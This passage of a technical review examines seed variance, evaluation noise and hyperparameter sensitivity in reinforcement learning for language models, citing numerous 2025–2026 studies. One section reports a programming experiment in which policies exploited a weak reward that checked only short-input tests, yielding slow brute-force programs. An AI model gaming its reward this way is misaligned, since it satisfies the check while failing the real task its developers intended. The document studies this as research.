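They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between these tests, but 15 is too high. With independently sampled answers to 30 problems, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which it reaches only if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their detailed results mostly show standard deviations of 3 to 6 points on AIME and AMC, with a maximum of 9.0, so 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst test. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation is usually below 2 points.

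Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, three tests of the same model would span 8.5 points on average, which is more than the gain many papers claim for a new method. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten tests on small benchmarks. Averaging ten tests would reduce the standard deviation from 5 points to 1.6.

Test settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Testing one 1.5-billion-parameter model on five computer clusters gave AIME averages up to 8 points apart. Some of that gap is probably sampling noise that remained after averaging. If single tests had a standard deviation of 6 points, five averages of ten tests each would span about 4 points by chance.

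They then retested published models under uniform conditions. The table shows averages and standard deviations across evaluation seeds, with each starting model listed above the models trained from it by RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
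| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the new tests showed no significant improvement. Open-RS2's lead over the R1-Distill model on AIME 2024 is 2.6 points, which is less than the difference's standard error of 2.9 points with ten tests of each model. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is over three times its standard error, and its lead on AIME 2025 is 8.0 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues count DeepScaleR as the only robust improvement on the R1-Distill model, although FastCuRL's scores are not far below DeepScaleR's.

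RL on base models held up better. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500 but nothing on AIME 2025. The MATH-500 gain is far larger than evaluation noise could produce, though the choice of prompt template may account for some of it.

A chart in the paper shows most of the RL models' average scores falling within the spread of the starting model's scores on individual test runs. This comparison understates the improvements, because an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. A larger limitation is that each row of the table describes only one trained model, so evaluating DeepScaleR with ten seeds measures how good that model is, but not whether the same recipe would produce an equally good model again.

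### Spread between training runs

Few teams train a language model more than once with the same settings, and those that do usually stop at three runs. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used RL to train models of two sizes on competitive programming problems. For each size, they ran three seeds with each of three versions of the reward. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and three seeds, then sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems. The table adds three results from work described earlier.

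| Task | Model size | Runs | Measure | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Khatri and colleagues) | 8B | 3 | Fitted final accuracy | Within 1.5 points |
| Programming (Zheng and colleagues) | 32B | 3 per reward | Solved on one attempt | Standard deviation of 0.5 points or less |
| Programming (Zheng and colleagues) | 7B | 3 per reward | Solved on one attempt | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points |
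| AIME 2022–2024 (Cao and colleagues) | 7B | 3 | Solved on one attempt | 7.6% to 8.7% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (Cao and colleagues) | 7B | 3 | Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 43.3% to 47.8% |
| Clicking the right screen element (Li Chen and colleagues) | 2B | 3 | Accuracy on three tests | Ranges of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points |
| Sudoku from images (*AdaC-GRPO*) | 7B | 3 | Puzzles solved | Standard deviation of 0.9 points |

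These differences are small compared with those in robotics, where Henderson and colleagues could split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups whose results looked like those of different algorithms. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some give a range, which grows with the number of runs, and others give a standard deviation, which doesn't. Most rows also include some evaluation noise.

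The clicking experiment separates variation in training from variation in testing most cleanly. The software always chose the model's most probable token during testing, so there was no sampling. Li Chen and colleagues tested one model three times on different processors and got identical results, including 278 correct out of 510 on one benchmark. Any difference in results between their three training runs therefore came from training. All three runs started from the same supervised checkpoint, so the differences don't include variation from the supervised stage.

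They state that on every benchmark, the spread between seeds is smaller than the gap between their best method and the weaker alternatives. This is true of the two outside benchmarks they repeated, but on screens like those in training, the best method and the supervised checkpoint without RL both scored 76.5%.

In the programming experiments, results varied more between seeds at 7 billion parameters, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to smaller models being more sensitive to initialisation. All runs of a given size start from the same checkpoint, so different initial weights can't be the reason, but smaller models may be more sensitive to the seed's other effects.

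### One seed as the main result

The AIME experiment shows how a single seed can affect a paper's conclusions. Cao and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, which gives more credit to correct answers that use an uncommon approach. They used seed 42 for the main comparison and repeated it with two others:

| Seed | GRPO, one attempt | New method, one attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
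|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

The paper concludes from seed 42 that the new method's gain over many attempts doesn't come at the expense of the first attempt, where the method is a point ahead with that seed. With the other two seeds it is slightly behind on the first attempt, and its average lead across all three is only 0.1 points. The advantage over 256 attempts is more convincing, since it appears with all three seeds and averages 3.4 points. Even so, a t-test that treats the six runs as independent gives a t-value of about 1.5, which is well short of significance.

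The two measures contain different amounts of evaluation noise. The score for one attempt averages over 23,040 sampled answers, so sampling alone gives it a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, and most of GRPO's variation from 7.6% to 8.7% must come from training. The score for 256 attempts depends on problems that the model almost never solves. The new method's model solved eight problems that GRPO's model missed, but it gave only 12 correct answers across all eight. A problem that averages 1.5 correct answers per 256 attempts will have none about 22% of the time. A dozen such problems would give the score a standard deviation of 1.6 points even if the model didn't change. GRPO's three scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so evaluation noise could account for much of their variation.

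Reusing a seed didn't reproduce the result either. For a separate set of comparisons, Cao and colleagues trained GRPO again with seed 42 and the same settings. The new model solved 37.8% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 41.7% for the first model. That gap is larger than any between the three seeds in the main experiment. The second test sampled half as many answers, which makes its score noisier, and neither test used a fixed evaluation seed. Rounding differences could also have made the two training runs diverge.

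### What three runs can miss

Three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed and three runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.26 to 3.1 points. With ten runs, it would be 0.34 to 0.91 points. Any of the small figures in the table could therefore be several times too low, although it's less likely that all of them are.

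A normal distribution also doesn't account for occasional collapses, which are the failures that matter most. If nine runs in ten finish within a point of each other and the tenth collapses, a set of three runs will contain no collapse 73% of the time, and the recipe will look steady. Three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 71%. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure.

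Published runs may also be better than typical runs. When a run collapses, teams often change a setting and start again, then report the settings that worked. Some teams report the best of several seeds or the best checkpoint before a collapse, as in the early-pretraining and majority-voting experiments. We don't know how many failed runs went unreported, so the table is better evidence of the spread among successful runs than of the chance of success.

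Researchers have reported higher failure rates in some experiments. In the RLHF reproduction by Huang and colleagues, two of four runs with the smallest models failed, and five of ten seeds collapsed in the experiment with a judge that accepted empty answers. Both experiments had a flawed source of reward, while most of the runs in the table used exact checks.

The choice of average can also hide failures. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean is a steadier summary of a few runs, but it discards the lowest quarter of scores, so nearly a quarter of the runs could collapse without changing it much. They also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, which would show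 the collapses.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, apply a standard statistical calculation to deep RL. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two methods whose runs each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs needed for each method is about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

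The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The table rounds the results up to whole runs:

| Standard deviation | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 points | 392 | 98 | 16 |

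The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes that the standard deviation is known, and one run per method gives no way to estimate it. When the standard deviation is 0.5 points and the difference is 2 points, a t-test would detect the difference only about 56% of the time with two runs per method and about 95% of the time with three. Estimating the standard deviation from a few trial runs is also risky, since an estimate of half the true value cuts the calculated number of runs to a quarter.

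Running each method 98 times is impractical for large models. One of the 32-billion-parameter programming runs used 256 processors for about 44 hours, so 98 such runs would take about 1.1 million processor-hours.

Testing each model several times can greatly reduce the number of training runs needed when most of the spread is evaluation noise. Suppose a standard deviation of 5 points reflects 1 point from training and 4.9 points from a single AIME test. Testing each model ten times lowers the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference from 98 to 14, and testing it 64 times lowers it to six. Further tests help little, because the training variation alone would still require four runs by the formula.

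By the same calculation, Cao and colleagues would need about 11 runs of each method to detect their average gain of 3.4 points over 256 attempts, assuming the spread in their three runs is typical.

Papers often repeat their main comparison over several runs but use single runs to explain the result. *DyJR* (2026) proposes reusing recent correct answers to stop a policy from narrowing too quickly. Over three runs each, GRPO averaged 29.8% on six mathematics benchmarks and DyJR averaged 34.1%. To see which part of the method was responsible, the researchers compared DyJR's average with a single run that reused old answers in a more conventional way, which scored 32.6%. If runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting this 1.5-point difference would take seven runs per version. The paper acknowledges that its single-run comparisons don't establish statistical significance.

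### Behaviour can vary more than accuracy

Models with nearly the same accuracy can behave differently, whether they were trained with the same recipe or different ones. In the programming experiments, Zheng and colleagues varied how easily a policy could exploit its reward. One version ran only the tests with short inputs, which a slow brute-force program can pass, while another ran every test. They scored the 32-billion-parameter models on the full set of tests after 6,000 steps. The figures after ± are standard deviations across three seeds.

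| Tests used for the reward | All problems: solved | Hard problems: program ran out of time or memory | Hard problems: wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs only | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
| All tests | 61.6% ± 0.2 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The two rewards led to almost the same overall success rate, but on hard problems the weaker one led to twice as many programs that exceeded the limits. This difference is several times the spread between seeds, so here the seed had little effect on whether the policy exploited the reward. With all tests, however, the rate of wrong answers and crashes varied far more between seeds than the overall success rate did, partly because it was measured on fewer problems.

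In another experiment, the seed changed the conclusion. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent, and tested whether the model's written reasoning influenced its decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the starting model's decisions, but the abrupt ending alone could have caused this. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points measures how much the first half of the reasoning helps preserve the original decision.

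They ran GRPO with three seeds for each of two rewards. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correctness plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

A researcher who trained only with seed 3 would conclude that the model's decisions still depended on its reasoning. With seed 2, the same test would suggest that half of the original reasoning preserved the decision less well than filler. Both results were highly significant in tests on the individual conversations (p = 0.0000003 and p = 0.0015). Decision quality did not indicate such a change in the first of these runs, where the F1 score, averaged over speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before training and 0.520 after.

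Mendi and Bent argue that the sample size in a comparison between rewards should be the number of training runs, not the number of test examples. Testing one model on thousands of conversations measures that model's behavior precisely, but the same recipe could have produced other models. The same objection applies to the significance test in the AIME paper, which compared two models problem by problem and found p = 0.049. That result is evidence of a difference between those two models, but it doesn't establish a difference between their training methods.

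When each run is treated as one observation, the bonus has no clear effect. The averages differ by 5.6 percentage points, about one standard error, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 23 runs per reward. The runs with the bonus look more consistent, but three runs per reward are too few to establish that.

Tests of behaviour can miss differences between models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers that favoured Democrats or Republicans in varying proportions, using several sequences of supervised training, DPO and GRPO. Some models started neutral and ended with a Republican preference, while others had it from the first stage. After two stages of training, an instruction meant to override the preference changed 10% of answers in the first group and 2% in the second. The models differed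 in training data and methods, so this result doesn't measure seed variation, but it does mean that a study of seeds should test how models respond to pressure as well as what they answer by default.

### Are evolution strategies more consistent?

Evolution strategies train a model without computing gradients. Each step works as follows:

1. The software makes $N$ copies of the model and adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each copy.
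2. Each copy answers a set of prompts and receives a score.
3. The software rescales the scores so that they average zero, which gives $z_i$, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights. They claim that this method performs more consistently across runs than RL does.

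One reason to expect this is that each copy can always choose its most probable token, so chance enters once per copy instead of at every token. The method also needs no critic or importance ratios, and the inference engine can do all the scoring, which removes the mismatch between sampling and training software. But each step tries only a few random directions among billions of possible ones, and starts where the last step ended, so early luck can still compound.

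Testing whether one method is more consistent across seeds than another takes more runs than comparing their average scores. A study with a few seeds could detect only a very large difference in consistency. With three runs of each method, one standard deviation must be more than 6.2 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio must exceed 3.1 with five runs of each and 2.0 with ten.

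The comparison also needs to account for how much each method improves the model. With a learning rate of zero, every run returns the starting model, so the results are perfectly consistent. A method that learns slowly will look consistent too, because its runs stay close to the starting model. Scores close to 100% also leave little room for variation. A fair test would tune each method separately and compare their spread at similar average scores.

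In several rows of the seed table, the standard deviation between GRPO runs is already less than a point, so halving it would make little practical difference. Evolution strategies would be more useful if they succeeded in settings where GRPO sometimes collapses, such as long multi-turn tasks. The right measure there is the share of runs that fail, but detecting a difference takes a fair number of runs. If evolution strategies never failed in ten runs, GRPO would have to fail in at least five of ten for the difference to be significant (p = 0.03), because four failures would give p = 0.09.

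## Whether one recipe works without retuning

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how reliable a recipe is on one model and one set of problems, but developers usually want to reuse it on another model, with other data, or in much longer runs. If they have to search for new settings each time, the method is sensitive in the sense Adkins and colleagues measured on simulated robots, even if every seed gives the same result.

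### A curve for accuracy against compute

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a recipe whose results they could predict (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of these problems for testing, and every 100 updates the model answered each of them 16 times. They then described the average accuracy $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

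$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point. In the final recipe, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours and $B$ was 1.92, so the model made 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. With $B = 1$, it would have made only 76% by 8,000 GPU-hours.

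They fitted the same curve to runs with other settings. The last column follows from the fitted values.

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$ | $B$ | Ceiling | Share of gain made by 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final recipe, 8B model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 97% |
| Larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 | 97% |
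| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% |

The run with the larger batch lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest, but this was a fairly easy test because, according to the curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. A forecast of no further progress would have been wrong by only about 3 percentage points.

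The predicted ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, implied that the same run would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left the first 5,000 hours out of the fit instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

A rising sigmoid can't describe a collapse, so a good fit to the first half of a run doesn't show that the second half will be stable. Song and colleagues' slowest failure came after 320 updates, and a curve fitted to the early part of that run would not have predicted it. The evidence that this recipe is stable comes from the long runs themselves.

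### Why a part can look both essential and unnecessary

Khatri and colleagues began with a baseline much like GRPO and changed one thing at a time. Several changes raised the fitted ceiling, including a different loss, more precise arithmetic in the last layer, and permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

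They then restored one of the baseline's choices at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings matched to within 0.02, the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. The versions differed mainly in speed. For example, restoring DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, that version would need 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain.

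These results are compatible if some parts of the recipe protect against the same fault. Suppose numerical mismatch lowers the ceiling by nine points, and either more precise arithmetic or a more tolerant loss prevents this. Adding either one to the baseline would raise the ceiling by nine points, but removing one from a recipe that has both would not lower it, because the other still prevents the drop. The precision change behaved roughly this way. It mattered most with losses like DAPO's and made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the final recipe.

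The first set of experiments was also less reliable. Most of those runs lasted about 4,000 GPU-hours because the baseline became unstable at around 3,500. The researchers excluded the first 1,500 hours, so they had roughly 17 test results for fitting a curve with three unknowns. Some of the apparent differences in ceiling may therefore be estimation error or early signs of instability.

Removing two parts at once would show which ones can compensate for each other's absence. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four implementation details on simulated robots. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the same design would take 256,000 GPU-hours here, even with one seed per combination. Without such tests, we can say how sensitive a complete recipe is to a change, but not how important the changed part is in general.

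Khatri and colleagues also trained their model with their own versions of four published recipes: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Mistral's Magistral, and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. The GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. The MiniMax recipe, which already contained ScaleRL's loss and higher-precision last layer, stayed close to its predicted curve.

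ScaleRL had an advantage in this comparison, since its developers chose its parts using the same model and problems. They also changed DAPO slightly to suit their software. The comparison is good evidence that a published recipe can fail in a new setup, but weaker evidence about how the recipes would compare if each were tuned separately.

### Predictions for other tasks

The held-out problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the curves predict improvement on problems like those used in training. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on outside benchmarks mostly rose with held-out accuracy. But with smaller batches, outside scores stopped improving early while held-out accuracy kept rising.

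Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested predictions on a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued both runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the original compute. Besides the sigmoid, they tried a simpler formula:

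$$R = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and $R_0$ is the accuracy at that point. Each doubling of compute then adds the same amount to the score, without any ceiling.

Predictions for mathematics and for the average score held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The two formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well and diverged only later, so a developer at step 200 could not have known which to trust. The run on mathematics alone followed the formula without a ceiling more closely. The run that included code levelled off on several tests and on the average score, as the sigmoid predicted.

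Cheng and colleagues explain the similarity mathematically. In a simplified model where RL mainly shifts probability between existing strategies, both formulas closely approximate progress over a limited stretch of training. A good fit over such a stretch is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists, and even weaker evidence of where it is.

They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the mathematics problems with the same learning rate and number of steps. Both models' mathematics scores improved, so the settings carried over to a second model family in the domain they were meant for. But on many other tasks, their scores moved in opposite directions. Whether the recipe worked without retuning therefore depends on whether the developer cares about those other tasks.

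### Fixed settings on two small models

Small reasoning models are thought to need elaborate training schedules. Some published recipes divide training into as many as nine stages, with changes to the length limit, the number of answers per problem or the reference model.

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained without any of this. They used GRPO with DAPO's wider upper clipping limit, a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They applied these settings unchanged to two 1.5-billion-parameter models, both already trained on larger models' solutions. The table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks.

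| Starting model | Before RL | JustRL | More complex recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7% | 54.9% | 53.1% (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% (QuestA) |

The runs lasted 4,380 and 3,440 steps and improved without a collapse or a long plateau. He and colleagues estimate that the runs used about half the compute of the more complex recipes. The small leads in the table could be due to chance, but simple training with fixed settings clearly can match those recipes.

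The JustRL runs are another exception to the stability threshold that Song and colleagues found for Llama models. They used four updates per batch and a learning rate of one millionth. The product of the two, four millionths, is in the range where every Llama run collapsed.

He and colleagues then tried to improve the recipe with two common additions. One was a penalty for overlong answers, which had helped DAPO on AIME 2024. Adding it to this recipe made the score on that test level off at 50% instead of 55%. Adding an answer checker that rejected fewer correct answers as well lowered the score to 45%. Entropy settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in both modified runs, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the original.

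Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain these drops, because the researchers sampled 32 answers to each problem. However, they compared single training runs, so differences between runs could account for part of the drops. They also did not test the new checker without the length penalty, so its separate effect is unknown. He and colleagues suggest that a strict checker may push the model towards more precise work, but they have no direct evidence for this.

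JustRL needed no further tuning, but its settings came from common practice, and its training problems, checker and clipping range came from DAPO. Earlier teams had already ruled out many bad values. The result also covers only mathematics and one model size, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### Techniques that help only some models

Like the length penalty, other techniques have effects that change with the setup. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several popular techniques in one software framework. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base and "aligned" versions. The aligned versions have had further training after pretraining.

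| Technique | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit above 0.2 | Aligned models | Base models, which sometimes did worse |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better with an average within each answer |
| Not dividing advantages by the standard deviation | Easy problems, where training became more stable | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
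| Leaving truncated answers out of the update | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was small |

The result in the third row occurs because the model soon solves almost all the easy problems, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges updates the most at that point. ScaleRL may have been insensitive to the choice because it drops problems once the model solves them in 90% of attempts.

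The effect of leaving out truncated answers seems to depend on why they were truncated. With the short limit, the software cut off many answers partway through sensible reasoning. With the long limit, more of the truncated answers were repetitive or failed to stop, so leaving them out removed little useful information.

The best upper clipping limit also differed between model sizes. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model did best at 0.32 and the 8-billion-parameter model at 0.28. But 0.32 was the highest value tested, so the smaller model's best value could be higher.

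Liu and colleagues present these findings as guidelines, but some of them rest on small differences. In their initial experiments, RL improved the aligned models by only about 2%, which leaves little room for one technique to outperform another. Their published configuration lists a single seed and 500 steps, and every model belongs to the Qwen3 family. The broad conclusion that how well a technique works depends on the setup is better supported than any particular row of the table.

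One recipe for base models combines only two techniques: averaging the loss over all tokens, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It outperformed both GRPO and DAPO, whose performance on the smaller model collapsed soon after peaking. Like JustRL, this result suggests that adding more techniques doesn't reliably make training more stable.

### Carrying settings to another batch or model size

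Developers can avoid retuning if they know how the best setting changes with scale. A common rule is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets twice the rate. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this rule on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With the adjusted rates, the model learned about as much from the same number of answers with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the rate slowed learning.

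The rule is less reliable when the software splits each batch into several updates, as most recipes do. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight updates per batch, comparing batches of 512 and 4,096 answers. They raised the learning rate by a factor of the square root of eight for the larger batch. To reach 15% accuracy, the larger batch needed 1.4 times as many answers when the smaller batch's learning rate was 1 millionth, and 2.3 times as many when it was 10 millionths. They attribute this to the larger batch's fewer, longer steps, which lose more progress when the best direction changes along the way.

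The same rule predicted collapse much better. Without clipping, the large batch failed after 56 to 80 updates and the small one after 648, but both had used between about 30,000 and 50,000 answers. With clipping, the small batch took about twice as long to fail and the large one about four times as long. According to Li and colleagues, a run fails once its updates have moved the model a certain distance in a consistent direction. If so, halving the learning rate at a fixed batch size should double the time to failure. Song and colleagues' collapse times fit this pattern exactly, although the times were recorded only at coarse intervals.

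Even with clipping, results with the small batch depended on the seed at high learning rates. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, one seed finished with 22.9% accuracy and the other with 4.8%. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, the scores were 19.9% and 1.3%. Both rates are well above the usual range for full training, but a developer who ran only the first seed would have considered them usable.

The whole learning rate schedule may also need to change with batch size. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites earlier reports that a constant learning rate is stable with large batches. But with a batch size of 64, a constant rate made the policy collapse immediately under every method tested. Raising the rate gradually at the start and then lowering it prevented the collapse. Since the collapse was immediate, the gradual start may have mattered more than the later decrease.

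The best-developed methods for carrying settings over between model sizes come from outside RL. Their aim, as described in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), is to find the best learning rate on a small model and use it on a larger one. A method called μP makes this possible by adjusting the initial weights, the learning rates and the scale of some layers' outputs as the network gets wider. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that with μP the best rate carried over between widths, but not between training lengths. Longer runs needed lower rates, in inverse proportion to the cube root of their length, so a run eight times as long would use half the rate.

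RL developers can't apply μP in full to a finished model, because its weights already exist. Most of the RL evidence on model size comes from recipes tried at a few sizes. ScaleRL worked on both an 8-billion-parameter model and the much larger Scout, which passed the smaller model's accuracy with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for three model sizes in RLHF, and the only failures were at the smallest size. These results are encouraging, but they show only that a setting was good enough at each size, not that it was the best.

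The learning rate is probably the first setting to check in any new setup. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a preliminary search for settings to train Llama-3.1-8B to predict its own behaviour, a task far from mathematics. Moderate changes to the number of answers per prompt, the number of passes through the data and the RL algorithm made little difference. Raising the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5. Replacing the graded reward with a right-or-wrong one lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.57.

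### What laboratories' reports can show

The largest RL runs take place inside companies, which sometimes publish their recipes. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for the RL training of R1-Zero. They also point out that reports on Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and a MiniMax model describe many choices but include few experiments comparing those choices with alternatives.

Comparing the reports can show that a particular choice isn't necessary. Qwen3 and GLM-4.1V control the length of answers by interrupting the model and making it answer, while Kimi k1.5, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 use a length penalty. All five projects produced working models, so neither method is indispensable, although each may depend on the rest of its recipe.

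A report of a successful run is only weak evidence of how often the recipe fails. Suppose a recipe succeeds 30% of the time, and a company tries it up to five times and publishes the first success. The company will have a success to publish 83% of the time. A recipe that succeeds 95% of the time would almost always produce one too, so readers can hardly tell the two recipes apart from the published success.

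Changes made during a run can also hide sensitivity. If engineers lower the learning rate or return to an earlier checkpoint whenever the curves look bad, their judgement becomes part of the recipe, and another team can't reproduce the run from a table of settings. Khatri and colleagues' account of their GSPO runs is more useful because it includes the runs that diverged and the attempts to rescue them. A company could provide similar evidence by publishing the number of runs it started, the settings of those that failed, and every change its engineers made mid-run.
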